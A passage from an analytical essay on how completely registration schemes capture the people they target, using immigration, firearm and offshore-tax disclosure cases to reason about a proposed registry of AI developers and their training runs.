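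The survey undercounted EU citizens living in the UK, but by far less than the number of applications seemed to show. Some newspapers inferred from the applications that statisticians had missed millions of residents. Lindop (2021), writing for the Office for National Statistics in *Are there really 6m EU citizens living in the UK?*, said this was almost certainly wrong and gave a best estimate of 3.5 million. The census later found about 3.8 million EU citizens who would have had to apply. By the end of 2024, 5.7 million EU citizens had applied, and the Migration Observatory thinks emigration accounts for the largest part of the difference.

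Even official bodies confuse applications with people. The Independent Monitoring Authority's *The Evolution and Challenges of the EU Settlement Scheme EUSS* (2025) describes the 8.7 million applications received by September 2025 as more than double the original estimate. But that estimate was of people, and many people have applied twice, first for the temporary status and then for the permanent one.

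The 1940 count has a similar weakness. People unsure of their citizenship had to register, so the count included some who turned out to be American. They seem unlikely to explain why the count exceeded the estimate by more than a million, so the estimate was probably too low. The count doesn't show how many non-citizens failed to register.

If far more actors register than an official estimated, the official should, if anything, be less confident that the list is complete. Suppose a ministry expects 20 AI developers to register and 30 do. The ministry has learnt that it knew of at most two-thirds of the field, and it has no better basis than before for ruling out other developers who haven't registered.

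### A valuable status and doubtful claims

F can become very large when registration is worth a lot and officials can't easily check who qualifies. That happened in the United States under a special programme for farm workers in the 1986 immigration law. Migrants who could show they had worked in American agriculture for at least 90 days in the year to 1 May 1986 could obtain temporary legal residence and later permanent residence.

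The application window lasted 18 months and closed on 30 November 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Acts to Curb Fraud in Worker Amnesty Process* reported that officials had expected up to 500,000 applications. The paper's later *Falsified Alien Forms Held in Thousands* put the expected number at 250,000 and the final number at more than 1.3 million. Federal officials and immigration experts thought that between 250,000 and 650,000 of the applications were fraudulent. The Immigration and Naturalization Service, which ran the programme, had flagged 398,000 possible cases of fraud.

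Time's *Aliens* reached a similar figure using a different method. About 600,000 foreigners normally came to work on American farms each year, so at least half of the claims looked false. Sellers offered forged papers for $200 to $2,000, and some employers willingly signed false statements. Many applicants had apparently failed to meet the stricter residence test for the general amnesty, which had closed in May, and had heard that nobody was checking the farm-work documents thoroughly.

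The law allowed the government to end a person's temporary status if it found fraud, but the immigration service admitted that it lacked the staff and money to prosecute individual applicants. *Flashback*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, reports that the programme had legalised over a million people by August 1992. The Center campaigns for lower immigration, so it has an interest in the programme's failures, but the figure comes from the Labor Department. If the highest estimate of fraud was right, about 650,000 of the claims were genuine, so roughly 350,000 or more false ones must have succeeded.

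This register could also have been incomplete, since even a list with hundreds of thousands of false entries can omit many people who belong on it. By the same estimate, genuine claims alone exceeded the total number of applications officials had expected, but some eligible farm workers may still have been too frightened or too poorly informed to apply.

The British scheme also offered something valuable, but officials could often confirm residence automatically from tax records, and they had refused 630,810 applications by September 2023. Ninety days of picking fruit for cash leaves no tax record, and the only witness may be an employer who wants to keep the worker.

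AI developers would be tempted to claim the benefit of registering while disclosing as little as possible. They are unlikely to register invented training runs, since few would want the extra attention, but a developer could register its company, display the official logo and leave its most worrying model out of the filing. Its customers would see that it was registered, and that false reassurance might be worse than having no register.

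### What a developer would gain

Under the Carnegie proposal, developers would gain access to the market by registering. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful for companies, individuals and public bodies to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A developer would then register because its customers demanded proof of registration.

McKernon and colleagues describe how customers could check whether a model is registered. The government would run a searchable public list with a number for each model, and issue certificates and a logo. A business that used an unregistered model would face a fine. They compare this with the American rule that employers must verify a new worker's right to work. The scheme would need fewer inspectors because each buyer would do some of the checking. They expect it to work best between businesses, and doubt that prosecuting members of the public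 for using an unregistered chatbot would be worth the effort.

No current register has anything this strong. New York's daily penalty for operating without a filing comes to about 0.07% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million. McKernon and colleagues suggest setting fines as a percentage of turnover and cite the EU's privacy law, which allows up to 4%, or $20 million for the same company. Losing every business customer in a large market would cost far more than either fine.

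Public contracts would be easier to introduce as an inducement, because a government can decide what it buys without regulating everyone else. But they would only influence developers that want to sell to it. Legal certainty might appeal to more developers. A developer close to the compute threshold might register gladly if the office then confirmed in writing whether the law covered it.

A developer has to weigh these gains against the risk of what registration could lead to. McKernon and colleagues concede that developers have incentives to stay off a register, including the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation. They insist that their proposal is not a "foot in the door" for excessive rules. But they also list what a registry would make possible, including licences, audits, compulsory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Under current rules, it is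 less obvious to a developer than it was to an EU citizen in Britain that staying off the register is the riskier choice.

The larger difficulty is that market access only attracts developers with something to sell. A company that trains a model for its own staff, or a group that wants one for cyberattacks, has no customers who would ask for a certificate. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public deployment, so a model used only inside the company might never have to be registered. The incentive therefore works best on commercial developers, most of which advertise their models anyway.

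### Whether absence can arouse suspicion

Suppose 60 developers have trained models above a threshold, and ten of them have something to hide. Nearly all of the other 50 register, along with three of the ten.

| | Harmless | Something to hide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Absent, but the ministry knows of them | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Absent, and the ministry does not know of them | 0 | 6 | 6 |
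| Total | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Nine developers are missing from the register, and seven of those have something to hide. If the ministry knew about all nine, investigators could use the register to start with nine companies instead of 60, and more than three-quarters of their visits would be justified. Hadfield and colleagues have this sorting in mind.

But the ministry knows of only three. Two of those are harmless companies that forgot to file or misread the law, so most of the suspicion falls on the wrong people. The six that matter most attract no suspicion, because officials can't notice that a developer is missing if they have never heard of it. The three that registered despite having something to hide may even get less attention than before.

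An unregistered migrant has much more trouble staying unnoticed than an unregistered model developer. In Britain, employers have to check a person's right to work, so an unregistered migrant is likely to be found out when starting a new job. A ban on unregistered models would create a similar chance of detection when a model is sold, because a customer who asked for a registration number and got no answer could report it. A developer without customers would not face that risk.

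A register that covers only the harmless developers can still help officials rule out cases, provided its entries name clusters and runs, which New York's do not. Suppose officials learn from a cloud company or an electricity supplier that a large cluster has been running a single job for two months. If the register shows which developer was using that cluster and for which run, they can set the case aside in an hour and spend their time on the clusters that nobody has accounted for.

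## The case that registration windows list mainly the law-abiding

Sceptics of registration can accept that a list of harmless people saves officials some time, but they object that the burden falls on those people. People required to register will consider how a listing could harm them, and those with the most to lose are often the ones the government most wants to find. Registering may mean an evening of paperwork for a licensed gun owner, but an illegal gun dealer would be handing the police a name, an address and a serial number. If the owner registers and the dealer does not, only the owner has to keep the entry up to date, pay any fees and give up the gun if the law later changes.

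Critics usually support this argument with a low count, but a low count doesn't show who is missing. Call the people the register is really meant for its targets, and let p be their share of everyone under the duty. Then

completeness = p × (completeness among targets) + (1 − p) × (completeness among everyone else)

When targets are a small share of the people required to register, they hardly affect the total number who do. Suppose 1,000 people must register and ten of them are dangerous. A register could be 95% complete and omit all ten, or 5% complete and include them all. To show that a register misses its targets, a critic has to compare the registration rate among people with much to lose with the rate among everyone else.

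### The American pistol-brace window

A stabilizing brace attaches to the back of a large pistol and secures it to the shooter's forearm. The Congressional Research Service traces the device to a prototype for a veteran who had lost a limb. A shooter can also rest many braces against the shoulder, like a rifle stock. In January 2023 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that classified most pistols with braces as short-barrelled rifles, which owners must register under a 1934 law.

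Owners had 120 days, until 31 May 2023, to apply, and the ATF waived the usual $200 charge. Those who neither registered nor got rid of the weapon risked up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to *ATF Pistol Brace Ban Published in Federal Register*, a press release from the National Association for Gun Rights, which opposed the rule.

An ATF spokesman told The Reload, a firearms news site, that the bureau had received 255,162 applications by 1 June. Huffman (2023), a blogger who reproduces the report, also cites the estimate of three to seven million braces in the ATF's assessment of the rule and the Congressional Research Service's estimate of 10 to 40 million.

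| Source of the estimate | Braces in circulation | Completeness with 255,162 applications |
|---|---|---|
| ATF, low | 3 million | 8.5% |
| ATF, high | 7 million | 3.6% |
| Congressional Research Service, low | 10 million | 2.6% |
| Congressional Research Service, high | 40 million | 0.6% |

The top figure is 13 times the bottom one, although the number of applications is the same in every row. The larger estimates deserve less weight. The America First Policy Institute's *How the Administrative State is Being Used to Criminalize Lawful Gun Owners* quotes the research service as calling them "unofficial estimates", and the blogger hwfo, in *Why I Don't Trust John Lott*, objects that the service gave no source for them. Even the ATF's range may overstate how many braces the rule covered, because some people buy a brace and never attach it, and the rule didn't apply to unattached braces.

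Still, this register could be nearly complete only if the estimates were far too high. If the 255,162 applications covered 80% of braced pistols, there would have been only about 319,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the ATF's low estimate.

Lawful disposal could account for more of the gap. *Overwhelming Majority Reject ATF Edict to Register Pistol Braces* acknowledges that owners could also comply by destroying the weapon, handing it in or altering the brace so that nobody could reattach it. The ATF expected some to do this, and its analysis of the rule's costs has a chapter on permanent removal. Anyone who removed a brace in time no longer had anything to register. If owners did so for half of three million braced pistols, the register was 17% complete, and if they did so for nine in ten, it was 85% complete. The count of applications doesn't show whether an owner who didn't apply had taken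 the brace off or kept it and said nothing. There is the same doubt about a developer missing from a register of training runs, because it may have stayed below the compute threshold.

Some owners had never heard of the duty. In *Massive Non-Compliance with ATF's Pistol Brace Rule*, GunMag Warehouse concedes this but believes that these owners were a small minority and that most owners consciously chose not to comply. This is a retailer's impression rather than a measurement, though it may well be right.

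Other owners may have been waiting for the courts, and a federal court did strike down the rule nationwide. It found the rule arbitrary and capricious, and not a logical outgrowth of the version the public had commented on. The ATF had first proposed scoring each weapon on a points system, then replaced the points with a six-factor test. The ATF gave people with pending applications until 10 November 2025 to withdraw them and said it would process the rest.

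FastBound's *Are Pistol Braces Legal Again*, a guide from a company that serves gun dealers, explains that owners no longer have to register a pistol because of its brace, but that those who registered during the window "remain in a distinct legal position". This supports the sceptics' complaint about who bears the burden. People who met the deadline gave the government their details under a rule that no longer applies, while most of those who ignored it now have nothing to register. But these figures don't show whether dangerous owners were less likely than others to register.

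### Canada's declarations of prohibited firearms

Canada's recent window reached a larger share of the guns it covered, perhaps because it offered compensation. The government banned more than 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms in May 2020 and about 1,000 more in 2024 and 2025. From 19 January to 31 March 2026, individual owners could declare these guns and apply to be compensated for surrendering or deactivating them. The Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026) reports that 37,869 owners declared more than 67,000 guns. The number of guns had risen to 68,793 by 9 June, as officials finished processing cases that owners had opened before the deadline.

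The government told Parliament that individuals held an estimated 166,555 of the banned guns before the programme began, according to Western Standard's *Less than half of banned 'assault style' firearms declared*. The declarations cover 41% of that estimate. *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), by the gun-control group PolySeSouvient, puts the share at half because it divides by 136,000. That figure is the number of guns the compensation budget would cover, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026), and may differ from the number people owned.

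In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, a post for a gun owners' group, Wilson (2026) complains that the official figure kept changing, from 136,000 to 151,000 and then to 155,000. Each increase made the programme's results look worse, so the government had no obvious motive to exaggerate it.

Compensation claims from businesses are a better reason to doubt the official estimate. It put the total for individuals and businesses at about 180,000 guns, which leaves only about 13,000 for businesses. But businesses had claimed compensation for 74,073 by 8 June, according to Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*. Unless the two figures use different definitions, officials underestimated business stocks by a factor of more than five. If they also underestimated private holdings, 41% is too high.

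Owners who didn't declare haven't necessarily broken the law. Until an amnesty ends, they can deactivate their guns at their own expense, export them or hand them to the police without compensation. The amnesty was due to expire on 30 October 2026, but Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) announced an extension until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the ban, probably in 2027. An owner who thinks the ban may fall can therefore wait for the ruling and give up only the compensation.

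Provincial politics may also have kept some owners away. Owners declared 15,600 guns in British Columbia and 7,334 in Alberta, according to the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026), though Alberta's population is not much smaller. PolySeSouvient says provincial laws have stopped the programme from operating in Alberta and Saskatchewan, which leaves about 8,600 declared guns there uncollected. It also blames misinformation from the gun lobby for the low turnout. Without an estimate of how many banned guns each province had, nobody can say how much of the difference is due to politics.

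These figures cover hardly any criminals. The government sent notices to people with valid firearms licences, and only eligible licence holders could declare guns. A gang member with a smuggled rifle would have received no notice and, without a licence, could not have declared it. Western Standard quotes an internal government study from 2023 in which gun owners often called the ban wasteful because it did nothing about smuggling. The sceptics' description fits this window, which by design could list only owners the authorities had already licensed. Even so, by the official estimate, the window missed more than half of the guns in private hands.

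### Registering at the risk of deportation

The American registration of non-citizens in 2025 is better evidence of who stays away, because some of the people required to register had far more to lose than others. The law has required most non-citizens to register since 1940, but for decades the government had no suitable form for some of them, including people who had crossed the border without inspection. An executive order of 20 January 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security to get them registered and to make failure to register an enforcement priority. The department introduced an online form on 11 April 2025 and has kept it open since.

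Two official documents report different 2025 estimates of how many people this covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Alien Registration Requirements* (2026) says the department's 2025 rule estimated 2.2 million to 3.2 million. The final version of the rule, *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026), from the department's immigration agency, USCIS, gives the 2025 estimate as 2.9 million to 3.5 million.

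People had submitted almost 47,000 forms by 29 April 2025, according to a USCIS statement in Nepyork's *USCIS Receives Nearly 47,000 Alien Registration Submissions*. The total had reached 142,982 by 7 May 2026, so about a third of the forms came in the first 18 days of a 13-month period. Registration was between 4% and 6.5% complete, depending on the estimate of how many people were covered. Both figures are slightly too low if many of those people have since left the country or entered deportation proceedings, which count as registration. USCIS notes that its estimate allows for neither.

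Someone living in the country unlawfully had good reason not to file. The form went to the agency's parent department, which also carries out deportations. Before the form came out, the law firm Hunton warned in *The New Alien Registration Requirement* that any undocumented immigrant who complied might well face detention and removal. USCIS itself writes that the rule makes it "easier and safer" to enforce the law by providing more information about where non-citizens are. Wilful failure to register carries a fine of up to $5,000 or six months in prison, but the Congressional Research Service reports that prosecutions have been rare. For many people, the penalty that could follow from registering was therefore likelier and heavier than the penalty for not registering.

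Canadians faced much less risk. Many drive across the border lawfully without receiving an entry record, and they must register if they stay for 30 days or more. USCIS estimates that about 500,000 Canadians a year arrive by land and stay that long. Canadians submitted 78,944 forms, roughly 16% of that number. Everyone else submitted about 64,000, which is 2% to 4% of the remaining population under any of the official ranges, whether or not the range includes the Canadians.

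Canadians therefore registered at no less than about four times the rate of everyone else. Fear of deportation probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because Canadians were generally exempt from giving fingerprints, while most others had to attend an appointment at a government office. The agency had scheduled at least 34,742 of these appointments, and people had completed 20,302 by May 2026, though some of the rest may not have been due yet.

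The Canadian figure also counts against the sceptics, because it suggests that not using the form is, on its own, poor evidence of guilt. About five in six Canadians who stayed that long did not use it, although most had little reason to fear it. Some had obtained an entry record instead, which also counts as registration, and many others had presumably never heard of the duty to register.

In 1940, by contrast, millions of people registered within months, but the two registrations differed in more than the risk of deportation. The 1940 requirement covered nearly all non-citizens, while in 2025 people with visas, green cards or work permits already counted as registered, so most of those left to register had no papers. The 2025 registrants also had to open an online account instead of going to a post office.

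### Enforcement after the deadline

Supporters of registration reply that even if few people register during the window, prosecutors gain a charge they can bring later. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that an unregistered gun owner meant to hurt anyone, only that the owner had a duty to register and didn't. Canadian owners who keep a banned gun after the amnesty could lose their firearms licence and face prosecution. An American prosecutor can charge a non-citizen with failing to register, even if the police came across that person for another reason.

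This advantage has limits. Under the American rule on non-citizens, failing to register is an offence only if it is wilful, so people who had never heard of the duty have a defence. The offence can also disappear if a court rejects the rule behind it, as in the pistol-brace cases. The authority also has to find the person. According to GunMag Warehouse, ATF director Steve Dettelbach told Congress in 2023 that the bureau would not be knocking on doors. The threat of later enforcement therefore depends on some other source of information about those who did not register.

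Those who stay off a register are not a random sample of everyone who should be on it. Suppose 20 of an estimated 40 AI developers have registered, and two of the 20 have reported a serious accident. An official who assumed that the missing developers were similar would expect two more accidents among them. There might be none, if the missing firms are small ones that didn't know about the law, or ten, if firms with poor safety records are avoiding scrutiny. Persuading a few more willing developers to register wouldn't show which is true, so the official would have to find some of the missing firms another way and examine them.

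## The case that people register when detection becomes likely

An unregistered firm may also come forward if it starts to expect a visit from officials. The main evidence for this comes from secret bank accounts abroad. Governments have repeatedly asked owners to declare these accounts, on different terms and with very different chances of catching those who refused.

### When it pays to come forward

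Let R be everything it costs an actor to come forward, including back taxes, surcharges, lawyers' fees and closer scrutiny afterwards. Let P be everything the actor would lose if the authority found it first, and p the chance of that happening. An actor who weighs only these costs will register when

R < pP

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) derived essentially this rule for people who have done harm and can either report it or wait. In their model, the authority examines a random share of those who don't report, and charges those who do report pP or slightly less. This gives people who have done harm a reason to report it, but gives nobody a new reason to do harm, because the expected penalty has hardly changed. Malik had independently analysed self-reporting in 1993.

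Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. The authority examines 10% of firms and fines each offender it finds $1 million, so an offender's expected fine is $100,000. Without self-reporting, it examines 100 firms and catches about 20 offenders. If it lets offenders settle for just under $100,000, all 200 report, and it examines only 80 of the remaining 800 firms. It collects about the same amount in fines but identifies every offender. All 80 firms it examines will turn out to be innocent, but it still has to examine them because the offenders reported only for fear of an examination.

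Everyone in that model pays the same price for reporting, so either all offenders report or none do. In practice R differs from one actor to the next, and completeness is the share of actors whose R is below pP. Take four actors who would each lose $1 million if caught:

| Actor | R | p = 5%, so pP = $50,000 | p = 40%, so pP = $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | Registers | Registers |
| B | $100,000 | Stays away | Registers |
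| C | $300,000 | Stays away | Registers |
| D | $600,000 | Stays away | Stays away |
| Completeness | | 25% | 75% |

At either value of p, the actors with the highest R stay off the register. Actor D would register only if p rose above 60%. If D holds more money than the other three together, a register of those three is 75% complete by number but less than half complete by size. More enforcement doesn't always add registrants. Raising p from 11% to 29% would cost the authority a good deal and add nobody, because no actor's R lies between $110,000 and $290,000.

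P and p also differ between actors. Dividing the rule by P gives p > R/P, so the more registering would harm an actor relative to getting caught, the higher the chance of detection must be before it registers. An actor whose R exceeds P won't register even if detection is certain. An actor skilled at hiding can also have a low p when everyone else's is high. The rule therefore partly supports the sceptics. A stronger threat makes the register more complete, but the actors still missing tend to be those with the most to lose by registering or those best at hiding.

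### American accounts in foreign banks

American banks report the interest they pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but for decades most foreign banks reported nothing. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts had to report them each year. Bank secrecy laws in countries such as Switzerland kept the probability of detection, p, very low for anyone who didn't.

*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) describes how that changed. A former employee of the Swiss bank UBS revealed that its staff were helping Americans evade tax. In July 2008 a federal judge allowed the IRS to demand details of the bank's American customers without knowing their names. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle a criminal case, and under an agreement between the American and Swiss governments it identified 4,450 of its 52,000 American customers.

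The IRS ran a disclosure window from March to October 2009. Participants had to correct six years of tax returns and pay the missing tax with interest, a penalty of 20% of that tax, and a surcharge of 20% of the account's value. In return, they escaped prosecution. People the IRS was already investigating couldn't join.

*Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2014) cites an IRS example in which the owner of $1 million earning 5% a year would pay $368,000 in the programme (R), or $2,306,000 if the IRS found the account first (P). In money alone, coming forward was worthwhile if the chance of detection, p, was above R/P, or 16%. If UBS had drawn its 4,450 names at random, each customer would have had only an 8.6% chance of being among them. But people widely believed that the list contained the wealthiest and most blatant evaders, whose chances were therefore much higher. The risk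 of prison also made P larger than the money alone.

Congress then went much further with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which became law in March 2010. It requires foreign banks to report all their American customers' accounts and imposes a 30% withholding tax on the American income of banks that refuse. For an account that a bank reports correctly, p is close to 100%. The first reports weren't due until 2015, but account owners could anticipate them.

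The IRS ran four disclosure programmes between 2003 and 2012. GAO's *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares them:

| Programme | Standard surcharge on the account's value | Disclosures | Money collected by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2003 | None | 1,321 | $200 million |
| March to October 2009 | 20% | 15,000 | $4.1 billion |
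| February to September 2011 | 25% | 18,000 | $1.4 billion |
| From January 2012, no closing date | 27.5% | About 5,000 by early 2013 | Not available |

The cheapest programme attracted the fewest people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 2003 offer lasted only three months and, as Langenmayr notes, was aimed mostly at people using offshore payment cards. Even so, generous terms don't easily explain the later numbers, since the surcharge went up each time.

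IRS officials told GAO that publicity about the court orders had done the most to increase participation, because the banks and countries named in the orders matched those where participants held accounts. GAO's review of case files supported this view. From a sample of 30 files, GAO estimated that 70% of participants with surcharges of $1 million or more had accounts at UBS, though with so few files the true share could be anywhere from 51% to 85%.

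The window also increased the threat to people who hadn't yet used it. Participants named other Swiss banks and the advisers who had helped them hide money. The American authorities used these names to pressure more Swiss banks and pursue banks in Liechtenstein, Israel and India, so each disclosure could raise the chance of detection for other customers of the same bank.

But people can also respond to the threat of detection by trying to make it less likely again. Some owners in GAO's sample had moved their money out of UBS in 2008, often to smaller Swiss banks that generally had no business in the United States. They joined the programme only later, and GAO's files can't show how many others moved their money and never joined.

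### How much money came to light

Counts of participants miss anyone who started reporting an account without joining a programme. Johannesen and colleagues could look for these people because they linked the annual reports of foreign accounts to the list of programme participants and to individual tax returns.

About 45,000 people living in the United States disclosed foreign accounts for the first time each year from 2005 to 2008. In 2009, about 105,000 did. Of the extra 60,000, only about 15,000 had joined the programme. The increase was largest where one would expect to find evaders. First reports of accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to 4,500, and accounts above $1 million increased more than those below $100,000. Americans living abroad, who usually have an ordinary reason for a foreign account, showed no comparable increase.

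Some of the 60,000 may have been honest people who hadn't heard of the form until the news about UBS, rather than evaders frightened by it. Johannesen and colleagues therefore checked whether people also began to report more investment income when they first reported an account, compared with people who had reported foreign accounts every year. Reported investment income rose sharply among programme participants, as expected, and rose by less among the new filers outside the programme. The new filers' other income didn't rise, and American banks' reports didn't show the extra money, so it had probably come from accounts abroad. At least some of these filers had therefore been evading tax.

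In total, the crackdown raised reported investment income by $2.5 billion to $4 billion a year and tax revenue by $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly $1 trillion that American households held offshore at the time.

The $4 billion is income earned in a year and the $1 trillion is a stock of wealth, so their ratio, 0.4%, is not the share of the money that the crackdown reached. Someone with $1 million abroad that earns $30,000 a year has declared everything by reporting the account and its income, even though that income is only 3% of the balance.

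The extra income is better compared with the wealth in the newly disclosed accounts, which Johannesen and colleagues put at just under $120 billion, or about 12% of the total. The extra income is 2% to 3% of that wealth, a plausible return on investments.

The 12% covers only the accounts that the crackdown added, so it isn't a completeness rate. If owners had already declared $100 billion of the $1 trillion, for example, the declared total would have been $220 billion and completeness 22%. Nobody knows how much they had already declared, and the $1 trillion is an estimate. Still, the figures suggest that most of the hidden money stayed hidden in 2009, when the IRS had the names of some customers at one large bank but no general reports from foreign banks.

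Johannesen and colleagues cite other research that may explain where the rest went. It found that some owners moved their money to countries that didn't cooperate, and others put it behind anonymous shell companies. In the rule's terms, both groups went to the trouble of lowering p to avoid R.

### Coming forward quietly

Some taxpayers file corrected returns for past years without joining the programme, which IRS officials call a "quiet disclosure". They pay the missing tax but avoid the surcharge on the account. Others start reporting the account on their next return as if they had just opened it, and pay nothing for past years unless the IRS audits them.

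To find the first group, GAO looked for people outside the programme who had filed both late or corrected tax returns and late or corrected account reports for 2003 to 2008. It found 10,595 people. The IRS had reviewed several thousand returns using narrower methods and identified only several hundred quiet disclosures. GAO's number is an upper estimate for its method, because only an examination can show whether someone was evading tax. The IRS had told people who had paid all their tax but forgotten the account report to file it late and stay out of the programme.

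Johannesen and colleagues' estimate of about 45,000 is much higher because it includes people who started to report without correcting earlier years. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them is not the number of people who never corrected earlier years.

Account owners could also disclose quietly instead of joining the programme, and the rule can explain which route they took. Quiet disclosure had a lower R than the programme but left the risk of prosecution. People with large accounts, or accounts in Switzerland, where the IRS was most active, were more likely to join the programme. Less wealthy owners with money in the Cayman Islands had less to fear and could more easily risk disclosing quietly.

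GAO objected to quiet disclosures because they cost the government money and weakened the incentive to join the programme. The IRS also did not get the names of banks and advisers that programme participants had to provide. Quiet disclosers still appear on the register, though, so they don't make it less complete. An authority that mainly wants to know what exists today might accept quiet disclosure, but not if it also needs to know about the past. A developer that registered its current training runs but did not disclose last year's model would present the same problem.

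### France and the exchange of bank data

In 2013 the G20 countries agreed to make the automatic exchange of bank data the global norm. Banks report the accounts of foreign residents every year, and governments send the reports to the owners' home countries. The first large exchange was in 2017, and more than 100 countries now take part.

The French government opened a disclosure programme in 2013 and presented it as a chance to come forward before the exchange began. Participants paid up to six years of tax and interest with reduced penalties, and officials implied that they would not be prosecuted. By the time the programme closed in 2017, about 45,000 households had disclosed about €32 billion. A similar offer in 2009, when tax officials could see very little of what French citizens held abroad, had brought back an estimated €7 billion.

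Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues (2026), in *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital*, linked French tax returns to the list of participants and reports from foreign banks. Fewer than 150,000 taxpayers declared a foreign account in 2012, but nearly 400,000 did in 2018. The number reporting investment income from abroad rose more than eightfold.

Davoine and colleagues separated taxpayers who had declared a foreign account before the 2013 announcement from those who had not. The two groups reported similar amounts of foreign investment income in 2011 and 2012. After that, the increase came entirely from the group that hadn't declared an account, which by 2017 reported about €250 million a year more than the other. When the groups were divided by what they had declared up to 2010, the gap still didn't open until 2013, which makes it less likely that the increase came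 from people who had only just started to invest abroad. The true amounts are probably larger, because the data on foreign income leave out anyone who ever reported it on paper.

The share of this that came through the disclosure programme varied by year. In 2014 participants accounted for more than half of the foreign investment income that French taxpayers reported. Excluding them reduces the 2017 gap from €250 million to about €180 million, or by roughly 28%. Davoine and colleagues emphasise the programme's contribution, which is right for the early years, but by 2017 most of the gap came from people who had never joined. These people may have disclosed quietly, as many Americans did, or opened accounts after 2013 and declared them from the start.

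The French records also allow a check that was impossible in the United States in 2009. Davoine and colleagues compared what participants declared with what foreign banks later reported about the same people. From 2018 to 2021, the number of participants declaring an account closely matched the number in the banks' reports. The income they declared was slightly lower than the banks' figures, perhaps because some reported it elsewhere on their returns. Most participants therefore seem to have correctly declared the accounts that banks reported. The comparison cannot detect undeclared accounts that no bank reported.

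### What automatic exchange still misses

The banks' reports are incomplete too. In 2021 the French authorities received reports on about eight million accounts holding €312 billion. Davoine and colleagues could not link 30% of the accounts to an individual tax return, because the report didn't identify the owner well enough or because there was no return to match. These accounts held less than 15% of the money. Officials can't use an unmatched account to check a particular taxpayer's return, though the account may still have been declared.

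Companies owned 0.5% of the accounts but held 36% of the money, an average of €2.9 million per account, compared with about €27,000 for ordinary individual accounts. Banks are supposed to report the person who ultimately owns each company. If they get this wrong for only a few hundred companies, the reports would still cover nearly all the accounts but miss a lot of the money.

These percentages exclude wealth that banks don't have to report. Foreign property falls outside the common reporting standard, and Davoine and colleagues cite evidence that some people moved their money into it when the exchange began. Others bought citizenship in another country to obscure where they owed tax, so a bank might send an accurate report to the wrong government. The exchange raised p for money in banks, but it also gave the most determined evaders a reason to hold their wealth in other forms.

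### Whether an expected amnesty encourages evasion

The main objection to disclosure windows is that they reward people for waiting. Someone who expects lenient treatment for disclosing later has less reason to obey the law now.

Langenmayr models this by treating the window as an option. People decide whether to evade tax before they know whether detection will be easy or hard. If a bank employee later sells customer data and detection becomes likely, they can use the window, and if nothing happens, they stay hidden. Suppose someone owes $100 in tax and would pay $300 in total if caught. There is a three-in-four chance that p stays at 10% and a one-in-four chance that it rises to 50%. Without a window, the expected cost of evasion is

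0.75 × 0.10 × $300 + 0.25 × 0.50 × $300 = $60.

Now suppose a window lets evaders settle for $120. They will use it only if p rises, so the expected cost falls to

0.75 × 0.10 × $300 + 0.25 × $120 = $52.50.

Evasion was already cheaper than paying the $100, but it troubles many people's consciences. Langenmayr assumes that it troubles some people more than others, so a few more will try it when it becomes cheaper.

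To test the prediction, Langenmayr looked at money that Americans held in a group of offshore banking centres, including the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and Singapore. She estimated what they would have held without the 2009 programme by using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries (77% Canada) chosen to resemble the United States in the three years before the programme. After the programme began, offshore deposits fell for both the United States and the control, but they fell less for the United States. Langenmayr concludes from this difference that the programme increased evasion.

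The evidence for this is weaker than the result suggests. Deposits include money that companies hold or that owners have declared, so money left in a Cayman Islands account would still count after its owner disclosed it. The euro crisis may also have reduced deposits from the European countries in the control. More importantly, the group of banking centres didn't include Switzerland. If Americans moved money from Swiss banks to the Cayman Islands after the UBS case, deposits in the group would rise even if nobody had started evading tax because of the programme. Langenmayr found a similar result with a control made up mostly of Denmark, but that doesn't rule out a shift of money from Switzerland.

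Supporters of windows can reply that a surcharge removes most of the incentive to wait. In the example, raising the price of settling from $120 to $150 brings the expected cost of evasion back to $60. The $150 is half of the $300 penalty, which is pP once detection has become likely. Kaplow and Shavell advise charging that amount or slightly less, which draws people in while making evasion hardly any more attractive. A government that sets the price far below pP to get a higher count is most likely to encourage the next round of evasion.

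A one-time offer should also help, because people can't plan around an offer they don't expect, but it is hard to make an offer only once. The IRS warned in 2009 that later terms would probably be worse, but it opened another programme in 2011 and one without a closing date in 2012. The surcharge rose, so the owner of a $1 million account who waited from 2009 to 2012 would have owed $75,000 more. But people who had doubted that 2009 was the last chance were right, and would have less reason to believe the next deadline.

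In Langenmayr's model, disclosure windows raise revenue overall, because an evader who hands over all the records saves officials the work of finding them. She therefore doesn't conclude that governments should abolish the windows. Most of the German tax offices that answered her survey agreed that disclosures reduced their work considerably. Saving work matters less for a register meant to find dangerous activity, where the harm from an extra year of concealment could outweigh it.

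### The window, the threat or the banks' reports

In France and the United States, the threat of detection and the chance to disclose voluntarily arrived almost together, so their effects are hard to separate. Germany offers a better comparison because evaders there could already come forward at any time, paying ten years of tax with 6% interest a year but no fine. In February 2010, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid an informant €2.5 million for data on Germans' accounts in Switzerland, and the press covered the purchase widely.

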